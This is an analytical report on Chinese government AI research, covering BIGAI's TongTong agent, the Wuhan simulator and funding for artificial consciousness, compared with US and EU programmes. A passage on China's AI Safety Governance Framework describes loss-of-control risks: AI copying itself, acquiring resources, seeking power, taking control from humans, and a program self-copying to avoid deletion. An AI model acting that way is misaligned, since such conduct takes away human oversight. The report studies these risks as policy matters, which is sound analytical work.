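BIGAI's best-known agent is TongTong, a simulated little girl whom the institute introduced in 2024. Visitors to an exhibition could interact with it, according to the South China Morning Post's *World's first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*. When its developers programmed it to like tidiness, TongTong straightened a crooked picture without instructions, fetching a stool if the picture was too high. If someone spilled milk, it found a towel and wiped up the spill.

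Both parts of the design are at work here. A value makes the crooked picture a problem, and knowledge leads TongTong to the stool. But this is a small demonstration in a virtual room that the developers built, and it doesn't show how TongTong would cope with a room or problem they hadn't prepared for.

BIGAI released version 3.0 of Tong Tong on 29 March 2026. According to Science and Technology Daily's *全球首个通用智能人“通通”3.0版亮相* (2026), the institute's staff say Tong Tong explains each step of its reasoning, keeps to consistent values over a long conversation, and reads books and watches videos unprompted. They put its mind at the level of a five- or six-year-old child. In the brochure, BIGAI says this age is based on many comparative tests but gives no scores.

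TongTong's age has not been used much like a measurement. According to a feature that Peking University's AI institute reposted, TongTong had already "grown" from three to six by 2025, which would mean its age did not increase with version 3.0.

Outside recognition adds little evidence that TongTong has a child's abilities. The organisers of Beijing's Zhongguancun Forum chose TongTong as one of their ten major achievements of 2024, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First General-purpose Intelligent Digital Person 'Tongtong' Selected as One of Top* (2024), but the award is evidence only of official favour. BIGAI also cites a 2025 feature in *Science*, *AI gets a mind of its own*, but BIGAI's copy carries a note that BIGAI and Peking University's AI institute supported the article.

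The scientific papers are more useful, though neither of the two that report test results gives any for TongTong. In December 2025 Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *TongSIM*, presented BIGAI's simulator, with 115 indoor scenes and an outdoor town. They connected 17 American and Chinese models to a virtual body and gave them eight kinds of household task. At each step, a model received images and a list of objects, reasoned about what to do and sent commands such as "pick up". The best model overall, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 24.53 out of 100. The best score on each task was as follows:

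| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a gift | 69.06 | GPT-5 |
| Counting objects | 54.00 | o3 |
| Setting a table | 28.68 | GPT-5 |
| Tidying a room | 23.22 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Building with blocks | 12.50 | Doubao 1.5 |
| Packing luggage | 12.38 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Doing a jigsaw | 8.00 | Grok 3 |
| Understanding buttons | 5.00 | Doubao 1.5 |

The results support Zhu's view that a model can be good with words but poor at handling objects. However, the models had no special training for the simulator, and all date from 2025 or earlier. The paper also does not show whether TongTong would do better.

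Peng, He and colleagues (2026), in the *Journal of Psychological Science*, compared four older models with children on similar tasks. They measured the children's abilities by asking parents online how well their child could do each of 124 things, and used 333 replies about children aged three to six. Researchers marked the models' ten attempts at each task by hand. On most tasks, the models performed well below the level of a six-year-old.

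The comparison is unfair in two ways. The children never did the tasks, so the study compares parents' opinions with a model's performance in an unfamiliar simulator. Peng, He and colleagues also left out things that are easy for machines, such as counting to ten and memory tests. That is reasonable if the aim is to find weaknesses, but it means the result isn't an overall mental age.

The scores also vary widely between BIGAI's own studies. In the comparison with children, some models scored above 50 for packing a suitcase. In Sun and colleagues' study, the corresponding versions of the same four models scored no higher than about 8 for packing luggage. The setting or the marking must have differed, and until BIGAI explains how, readers can't separate the model's effect on a score from that of the set-up.

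Peng, He and colleagues, including Zhu, also write that no agent yet has all the abilities of the "general" stage, which they equate with ages zero to six. TongTong may match a five-year-old on some tasks, but by its developers' account it can't do so on everything.

BIGAI designed the agent, the simulator and the test, so an outside laboratory would need to repeat the work. It could already do part of this because Sun and colleagues have released the simulator's code. If BIGAI also let outsiders run TongTong, they could test it and a current LLM on the same new tasks.

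### The robot centres

Most of the state's support for embodied AI goes to work much closer to ordinary robotics. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang included embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time, and eight leading universities have since announced plans to offer a degree in it. Hannas and colleagues list innovation centres in Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Hefei and several other cities.

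Many of these centres try to address a shortage of data for training robots. LLM developers can train on text from the internet, but no comparable store of recordings exists for robots doing physical tasks such as opening drawers. The Beijing humanoid robot centre, whose main companies include Xiaomi and UBTech, has assembled a standard dataset that different robots can use. Shanghai's centre aimed to collect 10 million entries of physical data by the end of 2025. In Wuhan, two companies and a local development zone set up what they say will be the country's largest centre for collecting such data.

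The newest results are mainly about movement. In February 2026 the Beijing centre released a full-size humanoid that keeps its balance on rough ground, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's Humanoid Robots See Another Upgrade* (2026). In March BIGAI presented a single control program that lets a robot do backflips and martial arts kicks (Beijing Municipal Government, *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'*, 2026). A robot needs that kind of control before it can do much in a real kitchen, but these movements don't involve choosing a goal. BIGAI plans to link movement to goal choice through Tongnao, a "brain" that would let robots make value-driven decisions like TongTong's.

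### Wuhan's two projects

Wuhan, a large industrial city in central China, has two separate projects labelled general AI. The older one began in May 2021, when the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and Wuhan's East Lake development zone announced a "Wuhan General Artificial Intelligence Platform". They wanted an AGI that China could control without foreign suppliers. CSET describes the immediate aim as bringing AI into the city's factories, laboratories and businesses.

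Much of this project exists. The platform has "general AI" in its name and consists largely of a data centre, a large model and their customers. The computing centre opened the same month with a capacity of 100 petaflops. By September 2024 it had reached 400 petaflops and reportedly served 300 companies. It hosts Zidong Taichu, a model for text, images and other data. The model's developers say the third version has 100 billion parameters.

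Peking University led the second project. In November 2022 it set up an AI institute in the same zone, with Zhu as chief scientist, to build a "large-scale social simulator". From the developers' descriptions, it is meant to work like this:

1. The developers combine data on individuals, groups and public services.
2. They fill a three-dimensional virtual city with software agents that have values and make their own decisions.
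3. The agents interact, and patterns such as crowding emerge from their separate choices.
4. Officials try out a policy on the virtual city and see its likely long-term effects before adopting it.

Zhu has mentioned using a simulator to manage very large cities and monitor the movement of people. He also argues that it would let social scientists repeat experiments, which they can't do with a real city.

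Less is known publicly about what the simulator can do. Wu Zhiqiang, the institute's executive director, said in June 2024 that the basic platform was complete. Zhu presented version 1.0 that October. In March 2025 Chen Shuo, who heads a BIGAI laboratory, described a virtual society of millions of people. All three work on the project, and CSET relies on their statements, Chinese press reports and the institute's material. CSET cites no test that compares the simulator's predictions with what later happened in Wuhan.

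BIGAI's 2026 brochure still treats the simulator as the second level of general AI, after the individual agent. It sets out ambitions to simulate up to 1,000 agents for a company, up to about 10 million for a very large city, and up to 10 billion for a whole civilisation of people and machines. Sun and colleagues report that BIGAI's separate household and town simulator runs stably with over 100 pedestrians at once. The two figures are compatible because a city simulation needn't show every footstep, but its residents would presumably be much simpler than TongTong.

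### A pilot for the country?

CSET argues that China is using Wuhan to test the idea that AI becomes more general through real work, in this case helping to run a city. If the system succeeds or seems promising, CSET says, the national government will spread it to the rest of the country.

Some of the evidence is good. China often tests policies in one place first, and Wuhan opened the country's first centre for new technology businesses in 1987. Zhu also describes the simulator as general AI, whether or not he can deliver it. He calls it a general-purpose agent "on a social scale" and rejects the more modest description of it as a "city brain", the usual Chinese name for software that helps run a city, or as a digital copy of Wuhan.

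The evidence for a national plan is weaker. CSET quotes the slogan "based in Wuhan, radiating to Hubei, and serving the whole country", but it comes from the institute behind Zidong Taichu, not from the simulator's developers. The slogan is also weak evidence of a national plan because any company hoping for customers across China might use it. CSET also takes an NSFC guide as confirmation of state support for the simulator, but the passage it quotes is about realistic simulation in general and doesn't mention Wuhan.

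CSET's third example is a social simulation from Tsinghua University, which CSET treats as a further development of the Wuhan project. But the title of the Tsinghua paper describes its agents as "LLM-driven", while Wu presents the Wuhan simulator as fundamentally different from LLMs. The two universities could be working on similar problems in separate programmes.

The simpler interpretation is that Wuhan wants a stronger AI industry and better tools for managing the city. This fits the computing centre and its customers well. It also fits the official body that backed the simulator's launch, an experimental base for "intelligent social governance" with a national title. Wuhan may therefore be a national pilot for governing with AI rather than for building AGI.

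Running a city would serve both purposes if it made the AI more general, but this step has the least evidence. CSET cites no experiment in which an agent learned something from Wuhan's data and then did better at an unrelated task. Officials don't need the AI to become more general. A program that could only predict where crowds would form after a football match would still be useful to the police in any Chinese city if its predictions were correct.

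## Whether artificial consciousness is a funding priority

The main national plans and research calls contain no project to build a conscious machine, so artificial consciousness is not a published funding priority of the Chinese state. The closest they come is one phrase in a 2021 call for young brain scientists. A few Chinese researchers work on the subject, and official safety guidance mentions machine self-awareness as a danger.

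### Four subjects that share a word

The Chinese word for consciousness, 意识 (*yishi*), also means "awareness", as in "safety awareness", so a search for it in government documents turns up many passages unrelated to machines. Technical writers use it more narrowly. In the popular essay *人工意识* (2025), Peking University professor Lin Zuoquan defines consciousness as awareness of oneself and one's surroundings, together with subjective experience, such as tasting the sourness of a lemon. A machine might have some of this awareness without having any subjective experience.

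People use the word for at least four kinds of work:

- **Studying consciousness in brains.** Neuroscientists ask what changes when a person falls asleep, or how a doctor can tell whether an unresponsive patient is conscious.
- **Building machines that model themselves.** A robot may keep track of its own arm, or a program may estimate how likely it is to be wrong. Engineers can test both abilities.
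- **Building machines with experience.** It would have to feel like something to be the machine. Scientists have no agreed test for this.
- **Regulating machines that seem conscious.** A lonely person can become attached to a chatbot whether or not it feels anything, so governments may want rules in either case.

Brain scans of coma patients and rules about chatbots are poor evidence that a government wants conscious machines. Research on self-modelling machines is better evidence, because some theories treat a model of oneself as an important part of consciousness.

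### Applying a funding test

It is reasonable to call machine consciousness a funding priority if a national plan or funding call names it as an aim and commits any amount of money to it. A call for machines with self-awareness would count even if it didn't mention subjective experience. It isn't enough for reviewers to approve an unusual project that a scientist proposed, because that shows only that the state tolerates the subject.

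The obvious places to look for artificial consciousness funding are the national plans, the AI and brain megaprojects, and the NSFC's guides. Philosophers might apply to the National Social Science Fund, which has published a list of major topics for 2025. Neuroscientists and engineers can apply to a state laboratory for brain cognition and brain-like intelligence, which issued an open call for two-year projects in 2026. The table lists the item closest to artificial consciousness in each source.

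| Plan or call | Closest item | Money attached? |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 Plan | Brain-inspired perception, learning and memory | Not in the plan itself |
| Brain project, 2021 | "Self-consciousness", in a list of functions to study | Up to 5 million yuan a project |
| AI megaproject, 2022 | Theory of "more general" AI | Up to 40 million yuan |
| NSFC guide, 2025 | A "humanlike cognitive learning framework" | About 3 million yuan |
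| National Social Science Fund, 2025 | Giving generative AI the right values | Yes |
| Brain laboratory, 2026 | Brain-inspired models and embodied AI | Yes |
| 15th Five-Year Plan | A brain-inspired general intelligence system | Not in the plan itself |

Most of these entries clearly don't show that artificial consciousness is a funding priority. The NSFC's "humanlike" framework is its topic on embodied AI, and a robot could learn as a child does without feeling anything. The NSFC's 2026 guide to the same programme, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2026年度项目指南*, lists three core questions, none of which is about machine consciousness: why deep learning works, how to combine rules with learning, and how to use the resulting methods in science.

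The AI megaproject has even less to do with artificial consciousness. In 2022 China's Ministry of Science and Technology organised it around big data, autonomous systems, groups of cooperating machines, collaboration between people and machines, and the combination of different media. By 2026 the programme office's stated aims covered leadership in AI theory, uses in the economy and national defence, competitive industries, and laws and ethical rules. An autonomous vehicle or a military application may need good information about its own condition, but it does not need conscious experience.

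The social science list is a useful check because its compilers don't have to promise a working machine. Three of its first 30 topics are about AI: intellectual property, the aesthetics of AI-made content, and values in generative AI. Several others are philosophical, including one on the ethics of life, but none of the 30 asks whether a machine could have a mind. The brain laboratory did not ask for work on consciousness itself either. Its seven subjects include how the brain perceives time and how it forms concepts, either of which might interest a philosopher of consciousness.

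### The nearest miss

The science ministry's guide to the 2021 brain project call, *脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南* (2021), included a topic for young scientists on analysing the brain's networks in order to build brain-like intelligence. The ministry wanted them to study the "brain-like computing principles" of several functions, listing self-consciousness (自我意识) first, followed by abstract and logical reasoning, imagination and creativity, numbers, and the imitation of behaviour.

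This topic nearly qualifies as evidence that artificial consciousness is a funding priority, since the call is national, the funding is real and the work is meant to help machines. But its stated aim is brain-like intelligence, and self-consciousness is only one of the functions that might contribute to it. The topic also invites any other research with the same aim, so a team could win a grant of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) without studying self-consciousness.

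The ministry also set no required results for this topic, though elsewhere in the guide it asked one team to fit at least 100 million artificial devices on a brain-like chip. If making a machine self-conscious had been an important goal, officials would probably have said what a successful project should produce.

The term may also mean something more modest than it sounds. In a separate neuroscience topic, the ministry asked for research on "bodily self-consciousness", the sense that one's body is one's own. A robot could have a simple counterpart of this sense by modeling itself and distinguishing its own arm from someone else's. Nothing in the guide suggests that the ministry wanted a robot to feel that its arm belonged to it.

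The state did offer money for work on self-consciousness in computing, so someone might reasonably object that the test is too strict. The offer is good evidence that officials didn't regard the subject as forbidden or absurd. It is much weaker evidence that the subject was a priority, because a priority normally needs its own goal and some way to judge progress.

### The larger sum for consciousness in brains

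The Chinese government funds research on consciousness in people and animals. The 2021 guide had a full topic on the neural mechanisms of consciousness, with places for two projects. One project would study how the brain combines information from different sources into a complete conscious experience, and explain the neural basis of three to five states of consciousness. The other would study sleep, anaesthesia and coma, develop ways to detect consciousness in patients, and look for treatments that could wake them.

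The call's budget allows an average of about 51 million yuan per project. At that average, the two projects would together get roughly 100 million yuan ($14 million), though the real figure could easily be half or twice that. Another topic, on brain-computer interfaces, included helping patients with disorders of consciousness communicate and recover.

This research could be a first step towards conscious machines. The brain project's planners hope that basic neuroscience will help AI, and a theory of how brains produce experience would help anyone who wanted to reproduce it. But when the ministry wanted neuroscientists to help AI researchers, it said so. It asked the team studying how the brain binds colours and shapes into a single perception to provide "a new entry point" for brain-like computing. It told researchers studying the brain's internal maps to improve navigation by artificial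 agents, and those studying language to build brain-like models of grammar and meaning.

The ministry made no such request in the consciousness topic, where the practical results it wanted were medical. The findings could still help someone build a conscious machine one day, but the ministry wasn't funding them for that purpose.

### What the public record leaves out

The biggest gap in the evidence is the brain project's 2026 call, whose topics only registered users can see. The National Natural Science Foundation of China allowed larger teams, of up to ten institutions, for five of the topics, so those are probably the most ambitious. One of them could concern machine consciousness, which would change the answer.

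Public calls also reveal little about individual awards. The NSFC makes tens of thousands of grants a year, many for subjects that scientists have chosen themselves, and a few may well have "machine consciousness" in their titles. Such grants would show that reviewers considered the work worth funding, but only a large number of them, or a programme that set aside money for the subject, would show that it was a priority.

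Funding through secret military projects or the internal budgets of state institutes is harder to rule out. Still, a government that wanted many scientists to work on machine consciousness would have to tell them, normally through a call for proposals. A small secret project is possible, but a large national effort that never appears in any public call is much less likely.

Academic papers on machine consciousness should also be treated cautiously as evidence of a funding priority. Wuhan University's library counted 6,188 papers on AI in leading Chinese humanities and social science journals from 2017 to September 2021. A literature that large was bound to include some discussion of machine minds, and even several dozen papers on consciousness would be less than 1 percent of the total.

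### Zeng's robots and the mirror

Zeng Yi's mirror test, in which each robot identified its own reflection, is the best-known Chinese experiment on machine self-awareness. The state helps pay for this line of research through the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which employs Zeng, even though none of the funding calls makes building machines that model themselves a goal.

The ability could be useful. A robot working beside several others needs to distinguish its own arm from theirs, and a mismatch between its expected and actual movements might indicate that a motor has failed.

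But passing the mirror test is weaker evidence of a mind in a robot than in an animal. Psychologists testing a chimpanzee usually put a mark on its face that it can see only in a mirror, and watch whether it touches the mark. Nobody designed the chimpanzee to pass, so success suggests that it has some broader understanding of itself. Zeng's team designed the robot's networks for this kind of task, so the robot's success mostly reflects their design.

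Even in animals, the mirror test is a test of self-recognition, and whether recognition involves experience has to be argued separately. Cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, have passed a version of the test, and biologists disagree about what this means. The same question remains open when a robot passes, and there is less reason to assume that the robot feels anything.

A better test would give the robot a task its designers had not prepared it for. For instance, researchers could change the length of the robot's arm without giving it the new measurement, and see whether it corrected its model of its own body, avoided places where it no longer fitted and warned a partner that it could no longer reach a shelf. Success would be stronger evidence of a useful self-model, but it wouldn't show that the robot had experiences.

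### Zhou, Duan and the Shenzhen conference

Zhou Changle, a computer scientist at Xiamen University, has worked on machine consciousness for many years and has also written about its philosophical limits. Duan Yucong of Hainan University has proposed a more formal model, DIKWP, which stands for data, information, knowledge, wisdom and purpose. The first four come from an old hierarchy in information science, and Duan added purpose to represent the system's goal.

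In the model, data, information, knowledge, wisdom and purpose can each be turned into any of the five, which gives 5 × 5 = 25 kinds of operation. In a program that helps a doctor, a temperature of 39°C is data, the fact that the patient has a fever is information, and what usually causes fevers is knowledge. Choosing a treatment that suits this patient requires something like wisdom. Operations can also run from purpose back to data, as when the goal of curing the patient determines which data the program collects next.

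Such a scheme could help people inspect what an AI system is doing and why. But it doesn't explain why any of the 25 operations should produce experience. An ordinary hospital database with a few rules could fit the same description, and hardly anyone thinks such databases are conscious. Duan would need a further argument to show that organised processing produces feeling.

Zhou and Duan both work at public universities, so the state indirectly pays for some of their time. The same is true of most Chinese academics, whatever they study, so it is weak evidence of the government's priorities.

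Duan also leads the World Association for Artificial Consciousness. The association and the World Academy for Artificial Consciousness hosted the third World Conference on Artificial Consciousness, a two-day event in Shenzhen in March 2026, according to *Shenzhen fuels global hopes for artificial consciousness, scholars say* (Zhang, 2026), an article on an English-language news site in Guangdong. The American computer scientist Jack Dongarra, who won the 2021 Turing Award, spoke online and encouraged different fields to work together.

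The programme covered neuroscience, psychology and ethics, but also social governance and the "intention economy". Several of the people Zhang interviewed talked about quite different technology. Seeram Ramakrishna makes tiny fibres for wearable devices, and Bi Siwen hoped to sell six quantum sensing products, including one for airport security and another for traditional Chinese medicine. Pan Yi, a computer science dean in Shenzhen, described using data to detect autism.

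Zhang identifies the conference's two hosts but no funder. The word "World" in its title and the presence of a prize-winning speaker don't show that it was a national project. Shenzhen may simply have been a convenient place for people with AI and electronics products to meet. If a ministry had sponsored the event or used it to announce grants, that would be better evidence of national support.

Private organisations support some of the philosophical discussion. In March 2026 the Berggruen Institute, an American research organisation with a centre in China, partnered with a Chinese bookseller to hold a lecture on consciousness, AI and brain-computer interfaces. The speakers drew on two prize-winning Chinese essays, according to the institute's *On Human Questions* (2026). Its Chinese centre had co-organised a workshop in Hong Kong two months earlier. HKU-AIH Lab's *After 'Consciousness' Workshop*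 (2026) lists talks on alien minds and on redefining consciousness for science and policy. These events help Chinese scholars discuss the subject, but they aren't a state research programme.

### Self-awareness as a safety risk

China's national cybersecurity standards committee (SAC/TC260) has written about machine self-awareness more plainly than the research agencies have. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*, published in September 2024, lists AI becoming "self-aware" among the ways people might lose control of the technology. The same sentence includes AI that copies itself, acquires outside resources, seeks power and tries to take control from humans.

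The committee kept the warning when it updated the framework in September 2025. The new version says "it cannot be excluded" that AI will make a sudden leap in intelligence and develop self-awareness (Jiang, 2025, *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, China Daily). The update also adds a principle about preventing loss of control and an appendix that calls for ultimate human control over AI. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) also describes growing concern about loss of control.

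The committee seems to use "self-aware" to describe an AI that recognises its own interests and acts on them. An AI could do this without having experiences. For example, a program could copy itself to avoid deletion, without feeling fear, because its training had rewarded it for staying in operation. A machine might also have experiences but no wish to control anyone. The machine's behaviour matters most for safety, and the committee could drop "self-aware" from its list without losing any of the dangerous acts.

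The frameworks also deal with machines that merely seem conscious. In 2024, SAC/TC260 warned that people may not realise they are talking to an AI unless it is labelled. According to Jiang, by 2025 the committee also worried that products with human-like manners could make users emotionally dependent. That worry makes sense even if no chatbot has feelings. Lin cites surveys in which most of the public thought chatbots were conscious, while most experts disagreed.

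An official warning doesn't completely rule out official funding. Governments sometimes pay for research on things they fear, such as dangerous viruses, and a scientist could argue that China should learn to detect self-awareness before it appears by accident. The science ministry's 2021 call and the later frameworks also came from different bodies, which may not have agreed. But the frameworks describe self-awareness as a risk, so they are not evidence that the state wants self-aware machines.

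### The European "Awareness Inside" call

The European Union has issued a call that comes much closer to passing the test. In 2021 the European Innovation Council (EIC), which funds risky new technology, invited teams to build machines with "awareness inside". Its *EIC Pathfinder challenge* opens by discussing awareness and consciousness as long-standing subjects of AI research, and states that "we do not have any truly aware artificial system yet".

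The EIC asked every project to work towards three results:

1. A concept of awareness that applies to things other than people, with some way to recognise or measure it.
2. A working demonstration in which awareness makes a machine noticeably better, for example a safer robot or a chatbot that understands a conversation.
3. A general method for engineering awareness, including its limits and the ethical and legal rules it would need.

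The EIC's reasons were practical. It expected awareness to make machines more resilient and adaptable, and thought that people might not trust a robot without it. TC260 took nearly the opposite view, but it was thinking of a machine that seeks power, whereas the EIC meant one that understands its circumstances.

The EIC also attached money. Five of the funded projects, listed in the European Innovation Council's *EIC Pathfinder Challenges*, were due to receive the following EU contributions:

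| Project | Subject | EU contribution (million euros) |
|---|---|---|
| ASTOUND | Virtual agents with "artificial consciousness" | 3.33 |
| METATOOL | Artificial awareness for inventing tools | 3.99 |
| VALAWAI | AI that takes account of values | 3.93 |
| SUSTAIN | Buildings that respond to people's moods | 2.55 |
| EMERGE | Awareness that emerges in groups of simple agents | 3.64 |

These five total 17.4 million euros, or around 120 million yuan at about 7 yuan to the euro, which is a little more than the rough estimate for China's two projects on consciousness in brains. The call's total was higher. ASTOUND alone was to receive more than four times the maximum for a Chinese team under the topic that mentioned self-consciousness.

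ASTOUND has the most explicit title, which describes improving agents' social skills through "artificial consciousness based on the Attention Schema Theory". According to that theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps a model of the body, and people say they are aware because of the information in this model. A chatbot could have a similar model of what it is attending to. Whether it would then be conscious depends on whether the theory is right and whether a software copy of the model would be enough.

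Although the call was about awareness and one project title included artificial consciousness, it mostly funded machines that model themselves or their surroundings. The building that responds to moods shows how loosely researchers could interpret "awareness". If a Chinese ministry had issued the same call, outside observers might easily have misread it as proof of a plan to build conscious machines.

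The call has not settled the scientific question. The EIC expected to sign the grants by about mid-2022, so the four-year projects were due to end in the second half of 2026 at the earliest. Researchers who surveyed the funded projects' ideas found that the projects interpreted awareness in several competing ways and that their techniques were still in development. The EU did not make the call a regular programme.

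From 2019 to 2021, Germany's research ministry funded a study of the growing belief that AI might be or become conscious, as ITAS's *Clarification of suspicion of consciousness in artificial intelligence (AI consciousness)* describes. The study did not aim to build a conscious machine, so public funding for "AI consciousness" does not necessarily mean that a country wants one.

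## How other countries' programmes compare

The most explicit official call for a state programme to build AGI came from the United States, not China. Other governments have also funded brain-like chips, brain maps and robots that learn from experience. The programmes can be compared by whether an official text names AGI or an equivalent, who pays, which technical routes are funded, how much funding there is and for how long, and who directs the work.

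### The call for an American AGI programme

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked lawmakers to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. This was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in every area of thinking and would outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task".

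No Chinese national plan goes this far. The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for the country to "explore" paths for general AI but doesn't define the term.

However, the commission can only give advice. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left this to the executive branch. He thought it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" in AGI. China's State Council used nearly the same phrase in 2017, but about AI in general.

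Congress has not created the programme, but it has given the Pentagon a much smaller task. In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" in the Defense Department. That December Congress included a similar committee in the annual defence policy act, under the vaguer name "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee". DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) describes the committee's subject as the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

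The Pentagon had until 1 April 2026 to form the committee, which must meet every quarter and report to Congress by 31 January 2027, according to ETO's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), a summary by a data project at CSET. According to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, the committee's members are senior defence officials who must forecast how AI will develop, assess what rival countries are doing and plan for systems such as AGI.

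An American law names AGI, makes a committee responsible for it and sets a date. The clause in China's Five-Year Plan does none of these things. But the committee's job is to prepare the armed forces for AGI, whoever builds it, so a government could want such a committee even if it did not intend to build AGI itself.

### The Genesis Mission

The American programme that most resembles a Chinese megaproject is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares it with the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but its purpose is to speed up scientific discovery with AI, not to build AGI.

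The Energy Secretary carries out the Genesis Mission and sets its priorities, while the president's science adviser leads it overall and coordinates the other agencies, according to the House Republican Policy Committee's *Launching the Genesis Mission*. The Energy Secretary put Darío Gil, the under secretary for science, in charge. In its launch announcement, the Department of Energy said Gil would bring together its 17 national laboratories with companies and universities to build a single research platform. This is close to what Chinese officials call the new whole-nation system.

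The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) proposes training "scientific foundation models" on research data and building agents that test hypotheses and automate laboratory work. Researchers would get access to them through a shared computing service, the American Science Cloud. The Chinese AI megaproject's first open call of 2026 was for much the same things, so both governments were using a flagship AI programme to fund AI for science.

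The projects are specialised. In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced 12 larger "Phase II" awards worth $159 million in total, which brought the first year's projects to 297 (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One team will build a digital copy of an experimental fusion device and use it to plan how to run the real one. Another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold to train models that could help engineer crops. Others are working on geothermal reservoirs, rare-earth extraction and chips that survive in space. None of these projects requires a system as capable as a person at most cognitive tasks.

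The 12 awards average about $13 million, ten times the average grant in the Chinese AI megaproject's 2020 call. American salaries are higher and many Chinese teams had to raise matching money, so the difference in the amount of research done is probably less than tenfold.

The total for Genesis is hard to determine because the government, much as in China, puts existing funding under a new name. IFP, a think tank in Washington, counted $320 million in awards for the platform and another $294 million on offer to research teams. Most of this money came from the department's regular budget, and some of it was for work that its Office of Science was already funding. The October awards may come out of the same money, so adding all three figures could count some of it twice.

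For the 2027 financial year, the department requested $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers at two national laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. A new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum would lead the work. The accounts in the Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) show where the money would come from:

- The $1.2 billion is unspent money from an earlier infrastructure law.
- The Office of Science would lose $1.1 billion, falling from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion.
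- Biological and environmental research, one of that office's programmes, would lose more than half its budget.

Together, the two offices would have only about 1 percent more funding than the Office of Science had the year before. Congress can change this request, but it shows that the administration was willing to cut other science while paying for AI. The computers would be useful for training large models of any kind.

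In its justification, the department refers to "self-improving AI models", which a consortium of laboratories is developing with companies to handle scientific data. Officials set no target for general ability. But AI that improves itself is central to many accounts of how AGI, or something beyond it, might arrive. The same words would probably have featured in an English-language analysis of China's AGI plans if they had appeared in a Chinese project guide.

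### “Super Intelligence” as a name for all AI

American terminology became even more misleading in autumn 2026. On 29 September, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents this as replacing one term with another.

The US executive order that renamed AI "Super Intelligence" (SI) kept the same meaning, because it takes its definition of SI from an existing law on AI, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, including spam filters. Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities, as Giella (2026) points out in *Trump's superintelligence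 rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Giella found in December that some agencies were still using "AI".

The order may yet have more effect, because it gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a legal definition for Congress, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Congress adopted a definition that required more than human ability, the label "SI" would be evidence that a programme had a much more ambitious aim. For now, a Chinese analyst who searched American documents for "Super Intelligence" could wrongly report that Washington was funding 297 superintelligence projects. English readers make the same mistake when they assume that every 通用人工智能 means AGI.

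The White House accord and task force use the same name, and neither is a programme to build anything. Trump signed the accord in late September with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. It is voluntary and in effect lets the companies police themselves, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune.

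A few days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Clayton leads with officials from the Pentagon, the Federal Trade Commission and the government's personnel office. It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Trump said it would make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence". Under the legal definition, this does not describe a race for AGI, although the wording suggests one.

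The group's early work has been about risk. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members commissioned a study of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and the control of models. One of the leaders is also building a system for companies to report hacks and other incidents. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

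### Private money and older American research

The American money that goes most directly towards AGI, including funding for the Stargate venture, is private. Trump hosted Stargate's announcement at the White House, but the government is not its main investor and does not choose OpenAI's research methods. As in China, private founders talk about AGI more openly than officials do.

Federal agencies have also funded the routes that CSET associates with China, in several cases before China's 2017 plan:

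- **Brain-like chips.** In 2008 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began a programme called SyNAPSE. It paid for the development of IBM's TrueNorth, one of the chips that Zhejiang University later used as a yardstick for Darwin3.
- **Brain maps for AI.** In 2016 IARPA, the equivalent agency for intelligence, began MICrONS. The aim was to map a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and use what researchers learned to improve machine learning.
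- **Continual learning.** DARPA's Lifelong Learning Machines programme, which began in 2017, sought systems that could learn new tasks while in use without forgetting old ones.
- **Child-like common sense.** DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme of 2018 sought models that would grasp objects, places and other agents as a child does in its first 18 months. BIGAI's simulated girl is a later attempt at something similar.

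These programmes weaken the charge that Western research is a "monoculture". Hannas and colleagues were mostly criticising companies, and the charge fits companies better than governments. But DARPA normally runs a programme for only a few years, so these efforts didn't add up to a standing national commitment. In China, by contrast, successive national plans have included a heading that covers research on spiking networks.

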